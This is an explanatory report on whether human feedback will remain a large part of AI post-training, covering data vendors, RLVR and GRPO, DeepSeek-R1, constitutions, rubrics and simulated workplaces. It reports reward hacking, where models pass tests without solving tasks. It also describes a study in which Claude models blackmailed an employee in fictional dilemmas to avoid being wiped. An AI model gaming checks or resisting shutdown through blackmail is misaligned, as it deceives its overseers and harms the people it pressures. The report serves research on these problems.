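The share could rise for a while if AI companies spend too little on tasks. Barber and Denain report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, while OpenAI's research computing was on course to cost about $19 billion in 2026. These are different companies, and the computing figure includes far more than training on purchased tasks, but the gap leaves room for spending on tasks to grow faster than spending on computing. The share would stop rising once the two reached the efficient ratio.

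Zhu and Kang's reason to expect a more lasting increase is that chips get cheaper and experts don't. Imagine a task that needs $1,000 of expert work and $1,000 of computing. If the price of computing halves, the expert's share of the cost rises from 50% to 67%. But if the model then works twice as long on each task, computing costs $1,000 again and the share returns to 50%. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly. But attempts have been getting longer, and companies train their newest models, which are rarely the cheapest to run. Whether the expert's share rises depends on whether computing prices fall faster than the amount of computing per task grows. Mechanize's calculation can't settle this because it keeps the price per token fixed while the number of tokens grows fivefold.

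Companies may also be able to replace some expert work with computing power. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* describes reinforcement learning as a way to "trade compute for expertise", because a model can practise repeatedly on a small amount of good human data. To the extent that this works, rising fees for experts would lead companies to buy less of their time.

Mechanize's argument is also about tasks and graders, and little of the money spent on them pays people to judge a model's answers. At Mechanize, an engineer invents a task and builds a grader that works "without human intervention", combining automatic tests with a language model that follows a rubric. Some environments need no expert judgement. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that overseas developers build replicas of websites by copying the originals, that these replicas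 often cost about $20,000 each, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them.

People still do some of the judging. Before Mercor delivers a task, a model attempts it ten times, and a mix of people and AI systems checks that the grader scored those attempts correctly. Mercor sometimes also collects people's preferences between answers to test the grader. If people reviewed all ten attempts, and the task then went through Mechanize's five runs of 64 attempts, people would have made 10 of the 330 judgements, or 3%. More computing per task would usually mean more attempts, which would make the human share even smaller.

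Erdil and colleagues' one-year prediction, whose year has now passed, was that AI companies would favour quality over quantity and pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. Some tasks cost that much, but Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare. Later, in 2026, Foody gave $2,000 as a price for legal tasks and a full range of $50 to $10,000. Mechanize's own tasks each take an engineer about a week. At its advertised salaries of $300,000 to $400,000, that is roughly $5,800 to $7,700 in salary per task.

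The typical price is probably lower than $2,000 per task. Foody says certain AI companies might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. Two such customers paying $2,000 per task would spend $2.4 billion a year, which is more than Mercor's total revenue at the time, about $2 billion a year.

In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a 2026 discussion from Mechanize, the company's engineer Stephen Yang says that AI companies want very large numbers of cheaper training environments. They pay more per item for evals, the tests researchers use to decide whether a new version of a model is better. Erdil, who co-wrote the prediction, explains that a typical training run uses each task only a couple of times, so the computing spent on it is "kind of small", whereas companies run a trusted eval again and again. He repeats the comparison with cheap tyres on an expensive car, but now applies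 it to evals. The prediction was therefore right about the most expensive tasks but, on this account, wrong about what most buyers want.

### More fields, more languages, more companies

Another reason to expect growth is that training on feedback is spreading, with data companies starting to recruit well beyond the professions that usually appear in AI benchmarks. The Information reports that one of them, micro1, approached Robby Hogle, who runs a heating and air-conditioning firm with 14 employees in Troy, Michigan. Hogle picks tedious office jobs, such as payroll and supplier invoices, and ranks how well different models do them. He is judging models' own output, but he doesn't know whose models they are. The rankings might be used to train a model or only to help a company choose between versions.

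凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese feature, follows a writer it calls Katya through two Mercor projects. In the first, hundreds of people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria, until the client cancelled the project without warning. In the second, Katya rated a chatbot's conversations with real users for tone and for how well it followed instructions. Only the second project collected human feedback in the narrow sense, so demand for it hasn't disappeared. Many of the users seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English, so the project shows demand for judgements about new groups of users but gives little evidence about new languages.

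The evidence on new media is also thin. 虎嗅网 describes a Chinese team building a model that handles several media. The team divided its work into more than 20 basic abilities and 80 or 90 fields of use, then looked for data to fill the gaps. That suggests a lot of demand for data, but it doesn't show how much of the data has to come from people. The same article says that a company that buys 100,000 examples may rework them into 300,000, which would cut the human-made share to a third.

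The most important new customers may be companies that train their own models. Foody expects many businesses to start from a capable open model and train it on their own work, as the coding company Cursor has done. He argues that an AI system needs information about both how people generally do a job and how a particular company does it, and that no model comes with the latter. For example, only a law firm's partners can say what that firm considers a good contract.

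In projects like these, people can account for most of the cost. If the 1,800 tasks in Mercor's run on GLM 4.7 had each cost $2,000, the price Foody gives for legal tasks, the data would have cost $3.6 million and the computing $500,000. Human input in the broad sense would then be 88% of the total. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that exclusive tasks cost four to five times as much as tasks sold to several customers. If $2,000 is an exclusive price, using shared tasks would lower the human share to about 60%.

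If thousands of businesses did this, the share of all AI training spending that goes to people could rise while their share in training Claude or GPT stayed the same or fell. More customers would mean more work for experts, but wouldn't change the mix of methods a leading AI company uses.

These businesses may also need fewer experts than Foody's forecast suggests. He says that people must write most tasks for the strongest models because nothing else can judge them, but that weaker models can learn from tasks a stronger model has written. A business that starts from an open model is usually training a weaker model. It could have a leading model write the general legal tasks, if the supplier's terms allow it, and save its lawyers' time for what only they know about the firm.

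## The case that automatic checks will shrink its share

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program marks the model's work, so the model can train on millions of attempts without anyone reading them. Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, judged that RLVR had dominated the development of language models that year, mainly in mathematics and code. Sellers of expert data expect growth because no program can mark a legal memo, but RLVR's supporters expect it to take up a growing share of training and reduce the share that uses human feedback.

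### How a model learns from a program's score

Training starts with a task whose result a program can check. Lambert's textbook gives the example of writing a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, where each number is the sum of the two before it. The program runs the model's function on three inputs and checks that it returns 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1 and 55 for n = 10. The attempt scores 1 if all three results are correct and 0 otherwise. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with a stored one.

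The model makes many attempts at the same task. A popular way to learn from them is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek proposed in 2024. It compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, for each passing attempt and (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58, for each failing one. The update makes the two passing attempts more likely and the six failing ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The updated model then attempts new tasks.

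| Attempts that pass, out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The rarer a result is within its group, the more it changes the model. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, reports that the number of questions a model always gets right keeps growing during training, so each batch contains less to learn from. The system therefore discards questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of questions with mixed results.

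That can take many attempts. If the model passes a task with probability p, it needs on average 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts to produce at least one pass and one failure, according to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025). That is 3 attempts when p is 50% and about 100 when p is 1%. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time. Even at 2%, there is a 72% chance that all 16 attempts in a group of 16 fail.

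GRPO keeps the older PPO algorithm's limit on the size of each update and its penalty for drifting from a reference model. It drops PPO's "value model", a second network, usually about as large as the language model, that predicts how well an answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which takes much less computing power. One drawback is that each attempt gets a single number, so if a passing attempt includes a lucky guess, the update makes the guess more likely too.

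Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named RLVR in *Tülu 3*, though the ideas behind it were not new. They used it as the last stage of training, after supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning with DPO. In their largest model, preference tuning raised the score on a test of chat quality from 30.4 to 49.8 but lowered the score on a mathematics test from 63.4 to 59.9. RLVR then raised the mathematics score to 67.3 and the chat score only slightly, to 51.4. In this recipe, RLVR complemented preference tuning rather than replacing it.

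### What DeepSeek-R1 achieved without human examples

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers tested how much a pretrained model could improve using automatic checks alone. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model tried. People's written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that went into them.

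DeepSeek called the resulting model R1-Zero. The model was instructed to write its reasoning and then an answer, each inside its own tags. A program rewarded correct answers and proper use of the tags. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the program scored about 5.3 million attempts.

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised it to 86.7%. Although DeepSeek had given it no examples of how to check its work, the model also began writing much longer reasoning, in which words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

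R1-Zero had probably seen some in pretraining, though. The researchers acknowledge that the pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, and many web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. OpenAI had used human feedback to train its models, so a little of that feedback may have reached R1-Zero indirectly.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which the rewards did not discourage. The model was weak at writing and at general questions. DeepSeek therefore started again from the pretrained model and built R1 in four stages, some of which reintroduced human input.

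Annotators first rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model imitated their rewrites to produce more examples, people checked the results, and the new model trained on a few thousand of them. DeepSeek then ran reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, with an extra reward for sticking to one language. In a trial on a smaller model, this reward slightly reduced coding performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable answers.

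In the third stage, the model trained on about 600,000 of its own correct solutions, plus about 200,000 examples of other work such as writing and translation. The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, which combined checkable questions with general requests, where reward models scored the answers. The reward model for helpfulness had learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek's own model V3, not people, had judged.

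DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the final 400 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

| Test | R1-Zero | After human-edited examples | After checkable questions | After 800,000 mixed examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, %) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
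| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions, %) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat quality, %) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The model trained on the edited examples scored twice as high as R1-Zero on chat but 19 points lower on mathematics, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Training on checkable questions recovered most of the lost points in mathematics but did little for the chat score. The final stage raised the chat score by another 25 points. Some of that gain may overstate the improvement, because a language model grades the chat test, AlpacaEval, and the reward model was trained on another language model's judgments. But R1 also did well with human judges. In January 2025 it shared first place in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users vote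 between anonymous models.

Human feedback had almost disappeared as a share of the number of signals. If every attempt in those last 400 steps received a preference score, there were about 205,000 such scores, compared with 5.3 million automatic ones for R1-Zero alone, and the preferences came from a model. But human feedback influenced behaviour more than that count suggests. The annotators' rewrites corrected a model's output, which is feedback in the narrow sense, and a few thousand examples based on them did much to make R1's reasoning readable.

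### Approval as a stand-in for success

Five months before R1, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained in *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024) why he expected more from this kind of training than from RLHF. He imagined using RLHF to train AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. People would pick the board position they liked better from each pair. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a reward model would learn to imitate this "vibe check", and AlphaGo would then learn to reach positions that the reward model scored highly.

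Karpathy gives two reasons why this would have failed. A position that people like isn't necessarily a winning one, and AlphaGo would soon have found bad positions, unlike any that people had judged, that happened to get very high scores. The real AlphaGo instead trained on whether it won its games.

He thinks the same problems affect language models. A reward model predicts whether an answer will look good to raters, not whether it solves the problem. After a few hundred or thousand training steps, the language model starts to exploit the reward model's errors, and may answer many prompts with something like "The the the the the the". The developer can add those answers to the reward model's training data with low scores, but the language model then finds other nonsense that scores well.

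DeepSeek's experience supports the second point. It trained R1-Zero on checkable answers for 10,400 steps, but stopped after 400 when it used preference rewards.

The first point depends on the task. The rules of Go determine who has won regardless of anyone's opinion, but whether a joke is funny depends on whether people find it funny. For jokes, poems and bedside manner, approval is much closer to the goal itself, although a rushed rater's approval may still be a poor guide to a careful reader's. Karpathy accepted that RLHF improves chatbots, and said nobody had yet found an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke.

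R1 showed that RLVR could work on a large scale where answers can be checked. Karpathy wrote in a review of 2025, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that RLVR had "gobbled up the compute that was originally intended for pretraining". He said models had stayed about the same size that year and that most of their progress came from much longer reinforcement learning.

### Learning from results

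Silver and Sutton, both leading researchers in reinforcement learning, extend the argument well beyond mathematics and code in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Sutton has a commercial interest in the idea. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience.

Silver and Sutton object to what they call "human prejudgement", in which an expert scores a model's plan before anyone has tried it. A model trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates, so the expert's understanding limits how good the model can get. They would reward results instead. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor could learn from exam results, and a materials-design system could learn from measurements of the materials' strength.

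The best example for those who expect human feedback's share to shrink is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 proofs that people had written in a formal language, then generated 100 million more, a thousand times as many, by practising with a program that checks proofs.

People would still have a role in this scheme, for example by reporting whether a cake was tasty or how tired a workout left them. Silver and Sutton count these reports as results because the user has eaten the cake, whereas an expert who rates the recipe is only predicting. But if a model wrote the recipe, the user's verdict on the cake is still human feedback. Users' satisfaction could also adjust the reward itself, for example by changing how much weight a fitness assistant gives to sleep and to steps. Silver and Sutton expect "a small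 amount of human data" to be enough to guide a lot of automatic learning. So even if they are right, human feedback could shrink to a tiny fraction of the signals and still determine what the model aims for.

The plan looks much harder to carry out in education or health than in mathematics. A program can check a sum in a fraction of a second, but an exam result takes months to arrive and depends on much besides the tutor. GRPO also compares several attempts at the same task, and a pupil cannot repeat the same year 16 times to provide them. Exam results are only a proxy for learning, so a tutor trained on them may learn to teach to the test.

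DeepSeek faced a mild version of the delay. Tests of real software took so long to run that it made little use of them in reinforcement learning, and R1 fixed 49% of the bugs in a standard benchmark, only slightly more than V3's 42%.

### Millions of attempts

RLVR's practical advantage is that it can score far more attempts than people could. DeepSeek estimates that the computing for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning cost $202,000. Having people score its 5.3 million attempts at $10 each would have cost $53 million. At five minutes per attempt, the work would have taken about 440,000 hours, which is a year of full-time work for more than 200 people.

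That comparison is a little unfair to RLHF, because its reward models can also score millions of answers. The more important difference is that a reward model needs fresh human comparisons to stay accurate as the language model changes, while the correct answer to a sum stays the same.

DeepSeek could therefore let R1-Zero drift far from its starting model. It gave the penalty for drifting a weight of only 0.001, and every 400 steps it replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero. Doing the same with a learned reward would risk the over-optimisation that the penalty is meant to prevent.

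A company that gets more computing power can therefore usefully spend much of it on RLVR, as long as it has enough tasks of suitable difficulty. Spending it on RLHF soon stops helping unless the company also buys more human judgements. This is a good reason to expect human feedback's share of computing to fall, even if companies keep buying as many comparisons as before. Lambert says that developers are using far more computing at every stage of post-training, but that a growing share of it goes to RLVR. He adds that human preferences "haven't gone away", though the methods for using them are changing more slowly.

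### Mathematics in 2026

Which work can be checked automatically also changes over time. When DeepSeek trained R1, it left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check. The math problems it used all had a number, an expression or an equation as the answer.

A program can check a proof step by step if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. Translating an ordinary proof into Lean used to take people a lot of work, but AI can now do much of it. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation* reported that this ability is changing mathematics.

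The results of 2026 go far beyond high-school competition problems. In August, OpenAI followed its disproof of Erdős's conjecture with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), in which each result solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem. In October it released results on 372 open problems at once.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. Of the 372 results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. They rate at least three as worthy of a Fields Medal, the highest honour for young mathematicians. 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. The average result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

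OpenAI's announcements are weak evidence about how its models were trained, so they don't establish that RLVR produced the October results. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes those results to an "internal frontier model", and Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. Practice on checkable proofs may well have been important, but pretraining on published mathematics, human-written solutions and mathematicians' judgements could all have contributed too. More than half the results came without a complete Lean proof, so the model can also do mathematics in a form that is harder for a program to check.

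The results are better evidence about the limits of human judges. Very few people are qualified to mark an attempt at one of these problems, and reading it properly could take them days. A company that wants a model to improve at this level can't rely on contractors to compare thousands of answers. It needs an automatic check, such as a program like Lean or an AI judge.

### The work left for people

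RLVR still needs people to choose the problems and decide what counts as a correct result. R1's mathematics questions came from exams and competitions, and each needed a stored answer. DeepSeek couldn't get the original tests for about 7,700 programming problems, so it had one of its models write new ones. It then kept the tests that correct submissions passed and incorrect submissions failed. In research mathematics, Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone has to check that the statement expresses the problem mathematicians posed.

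Hardly any of this work is human feedback in the narrow sense, so it supports both the sellers' claim that companies will keep paying people and the claim that feedback's share will shrink.

The case for automatic checks is weaker where a model can cheat them. A function that returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for every other number passes all three Fibonacci tests, and GRPO would reward it as much as a real solution. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that resistance to this kind of reward hacking was the most important quality of a training task. A model might search for a published solution or, when asked to fix a bug, find the fix in later versions of the code that someone forgot to remove. One founder said that making a grader robust takes "many many iterations". Models had come to cheat less over the previous year, but the problem was still a top priority.

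Karpathy's comparison with Go is too generous to RLVR here, because winning is the actual goal in Go, while software can pass its tests without working. Someone has to read what the model did to find out whether that has happened, so human judgement is still needed for inspection. This takes far fewer judgements than scoring every attempt. A fix to the tests also tends to last longer than a fix to a reward model, because once an engineer adds a test for n = 7, that particular trick stops working for good.

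Even when a model passes the tests without cheating, its work may not be good. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass the same tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs than others. Similarly, R1-Zero reached correct answers through reasoning that readers struggled to follow.

DeepSeek dealt with the mixing of languages by deciding that readers wanted one language and turning that preference into a rule. A program could then apply the rule to every attempt by counting words. DeepSeek found no such rule for writing. For tasks without a reliable score, it had people help create examples for the model to imitate and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. Its researchers describe scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open problem.

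## The case that people will write standards instead of judging answers

To make R1 reason in a single language, DeepSeek's researchers wrote one rule, and a program applied it to every attempt. Other developers are trying to do the same for qualities much harder to define, such as good medical advice or honest conduct. People describe what a good answer looks like, and a program or another model does the grading. If this continues, people will still shape how models behave, but mostly by writing standards, and will judge few answers themselves. A standard can be a set of general principles, a list of criteria for one question, or a simulated workplace with a built-in grader.

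### General principles

In 2022, Anthropic tried to replace human labels of harmful answers with written principles. For *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 short principles, most of them variations on the instruction to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content.

In the first stage, an assistant trained only to be helpful answered requests designed to elicit harmful answers. The researchers then told it to criticise its own answer using a randomly chosen principle, and to rewrite it. When a user wanted help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the assistant first recommended an app. It then criticised that answer for invading the neighbour's privacy, and its rewrite advised against the hacking. The team ran four rounds of this for each of about 183,000 requests, then trained a new model to imitate the rewrites.

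In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and another model chose between them using a randomly selected principle. The team used that model's confidence as the training target, so an 80% preference for one answer became a target of 0.8 rather than 1. They trained a reward model on these targets, then used it for reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

People still supplied 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, about 43% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. The principles replaced only their judgements of harm. Crowdworkers who tried the finished models found the new one less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm, and about as helpful. It was also less evasive. With too much training, though, it started adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

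Newer documents are much longer and cover nearly everything a model does. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 has more than 20,000 words and mostly explains reasons instead of laying down rules. It puts safety and ethics above helpfulness and contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. Claude itself uses the document to write training conversations and to rank possible replies.

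OpenAI published the first version of its equivalent, the Model Spec, in May 2024. Much of it sets out whose instructions take priority, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the company that built the app, then those of the user. Pairs of good and bad answers illustrate the difficult points. OpenAI originally planned to give the document as guidance to the people who judge answers. By the end of that year, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) had gone further in *Deliberative Alignment*, training OpenAI's models to recall the company's safety policies and reason about them before answering. Another model, which could read the policies, graded the answers.

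### Teaching reasons as well as actions

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, tested whether a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from examples of it. Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one of them, an AI agent reads in a company's emails that an employee is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. The agent can save itself by blackmailing him. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

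The researchers first trained the model on examples of the right choice. They had Claude generate thousands of similar dilemmas and kept about 10,000 responses in which it did nothing wrong. This only reduced the rate of misbehaviour to 15%. Selecting responses with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well. The researchers think the preference model's scores were a poor measure of how an AI should behave in these situations.

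The researchers then gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote the responses, such as being open about its uncertainty and leaving final decisions to people, and removed those instructions before training. Claude still made the right choice in every example, but it now tended to explain its ethical reasons too. After training on these responses, the rate fell to about 3%.

In the most efficient training data, a user described their own ethical problem and Claude gave advice, so the AI faced no dilemma itself. Claude wrote the user's problem, answered it, and then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution.

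| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Right choices in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Right choices, with ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Without the final step of revising answers to fit the constitution, the advice data reduced misbehaviour only to 19%, so that step produced nearly all of the benefit. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of its conduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests had not improved results on that assessment.

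In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, all written by a model. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In further tests, the benefits of training on such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

None of these experiments compared written principles with careful human judgement. A model wrote and filtered the responses in both the 15% and the 3% conditions, and an expert who read them might also have preferred the ones that gave reasons. The results do show how much training material developers can get from one document, since Claude turned the human-written constitution into millions of tokens of examples.

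However, the model may not have fully adopted the principles as its own. After this training, models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did. Anthropic has used these methods on every Claude model it has released since then. Even so, Lindsey (2026), a member of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, wrote seven months later in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update mentions recent unwanted behaviour by Claude and other AI systems, including cyberattacks on real people and systems.

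Teaching principles worked better than teaching actions in the tests that Kutasov and colleagues ran, but it can still fail in situations that nobody thought to test. They say that it can't replace good rewards in reinforcement learning, and that it wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. So a developer who writes a good constitution still has to check what the model does.

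### Criteria for a single question

To decide whether an answer about tenancy law is correct, developers use a rubric that someone writes for that particular question. A constitution doesn't help with this. On Conversations with Tyler, Foody discussed why AI companies need rubrics more than raw text.

Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord can keep the deposit because the carpet is worn. A lawyer might write these criteria:

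| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that landlords usually can't charge for ordinary wear | 5 | Yes |
| Explains how to dispute the deduction | 3 | No |
| Points out that the rules depend on where the tenant lives | 2 | Yes |

A grading model checks each criterion, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

score = (5 + 2) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.7

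Training then works as it does when a program scores the answer. A program's check is the simplest rubric, with one criterion that the answer either meets or doesn't.

Partial credit gives the model more to learn from. Suppose four attempts score 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. If only a perfect answer counted, all four would fail, and the model would learn nothing from them under GRPO. With the rubric, the average is 0.5, so training makes the 0.7 answer more likely and the 0.3 answer less likely.

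The weights can also produce misleading scores. An answer that only gets the law right scores 0.5, the same as one that gets the law wrong but meets the other two criteria, although the second is much worse for the tenant.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of training at Scale AI, which sells expert data. They trained one copy of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 scientific ones. Stronger models wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, using a reference answer as a guide. The model being trained attempted each question 16 times, so checking every attempt against a ten-item rubric would take 160 verdicts per question.

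In the most successful version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10, rather than adding up weights. The researchers found fixed weights easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the single-score version did up to 31% better, in relative terms, than training on scores from a grader without a rubric. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, it did up to 7% better.

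In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 of the HealthBench conversations and compared several sources of reward:

| Training method | Score on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's score, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader's score, after comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
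| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The human-written rubrics did no better than those a model wrote with a reference answer. Rubrics the model wrote without one gave almost no advantage over comparing each attempt with the reference answer. This counts against the idea that people will mainly write standards, because if models can turn a good answer into criteria, experts might spend their time writing good answers instead. But the model in training was much weaker than the models that wrote the rubrics, so the experiment doesn't test Foody's claim that the strongest models can't yet write reliable criteria for their own work.

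GPT-4o mini graded the answers both in training and in the HealthBench test, so the trained model may partly have learned to write what this grader scores highly. The smaller gain on the multiple-choice questions is more trustworthy because those questions had fixed answers.

These results also compare one kind of AI judgement with another. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) compared rubrics with ordinary reward models. A model turned each user's instructions into a checklist, and AI judges and small programs checked the answers against it. Of the methods tried on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, only the checklists improved results on all five benchmarks, with gains that included 6 points on one test of following instructions and 3 points on a test of general chat. These are modest gains on a small model, and several of the tests measure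 whether a model follows instructions, which is what a checklist captures best.

Developers can combine rubrics with automatic checks. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes an experiment that used automatic checks for questions with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended ones. Combining them worked better than either method alone. Another team used rubrics in mathematics to penalise faulty reasoning that happened to end in the right answer.

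How much human work rubrics save depends on how general they can be. Gunjal and colleagues also tried one fixed list of criteria for every question, such as being concise and containing correct information. The list did worse than rubrics written for each question, because it missed each question's specific requirements and common mistakes. A company can apply one constitution to millions of conversations, but for expert work it may need a new rubric for every task.

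### Simulated workplaces

Much professional work involves more than answering a question, so developers also train models in RL environments. Barber and Denain explain that an environment consists of the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the files, software and data those actions affect. Each task adds an instruction and a grader.

In a copy of Excel, for example, the model might be asked to make a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. In a copy of Airbnb, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one.

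Engineers usually build the software, and people who know the job create the tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that knowledge of the field and skill at writing prompts matter more for creating tasks than skill in machine learning. Josh Dzieza described the work in an article for The Verge and New York Magazine, which the blog Almost Social (2026) discussed in March. Mercor recruits groups of consultants, lawyers or bankers to play a team at an imaginary company, such as a mining firm that is considering a move into data centres. They produce a hundred or more emails, slide decks and forecasts, and one worker described doing this for several 16-hour days. Another team then looks for tasks in this setting that a model fails, and writes ideal answers and rubrics for them.

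Dzieza also interviewed Katya, whose first Mercor project was writing questions, ideal answers and grading criteria. She enjoyed it. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result. On a later project she did the same work, but she also had to write requests that the model got wrong. She had no extra time for this and earned $8 an hour less.

Finding such requests gets harder as models improve. A worker with a master's degree in linguistics told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week. By late 2025 he struggled to submit even one, because the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. The project then ended, and five months later he still hadn't found another.

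Barber and Denain's interviewees had other requirements for tasks besides resistance to reward hacking. If the model never succeeds at a task, the task may be impossible, so a second expert can check by attempting it without seeing the solution. Tasks should also vary in difficulty, so that as the model improves, it can start to do some that were too hard before. Ideally they draw on common skills, so that learning one task helps with others. One researcher complained that many copies of websites are too buggy to be useful.

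The interviewees found it easier to recruit experts than to supervise them. One asked how a company can make sure that its contractors are "not just using LLMs". Dzieza's article describes a retail specialist who had to write tasks that a model would fail. Her target time fell from eight hours per task to three and a half. She began asking ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to word requests that they couldn't answer, then used another chatbot to make the text sound more human. The standards that AI companies pay people to write may therefore be partly written by models.

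### Whether writing a standard is feedback

Writing a standard doesn't seem to count as feedback in the narrow sense. The lawyer who writes the rubric about the carpet may never see an answer to the question. If a model then grades 16 attempts, no person has made any of the judgements used in training. According to Barber and Denain, people in the industry draw a similar line, usually treating RLHF as separate from environments, and different companies and teams tend to work on each.

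Writing standards is arguably a form of feedback, because many standards begin with someone reading a model's answers. Katya had to see the model fail before she could submit a task. An engineer who finds a model cheating changes the grader, which changes the rewards for thousands of later attempts. Some of the people Barber and Denain spoke to also wanted tools that let researchers inspect an attempt and change it partway through. If the developer trains on the changed version, the change is human feedback even in the narrow sense.

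It makes more sense to count the writing as human input in the broad sense, and only the judgements that directly produce a training signal as feedback. Katya's verdict that the model failed determines which task goes into training, but the rubric determines the reward. If she had chosen between two answers, her choice would itself have been the training data.

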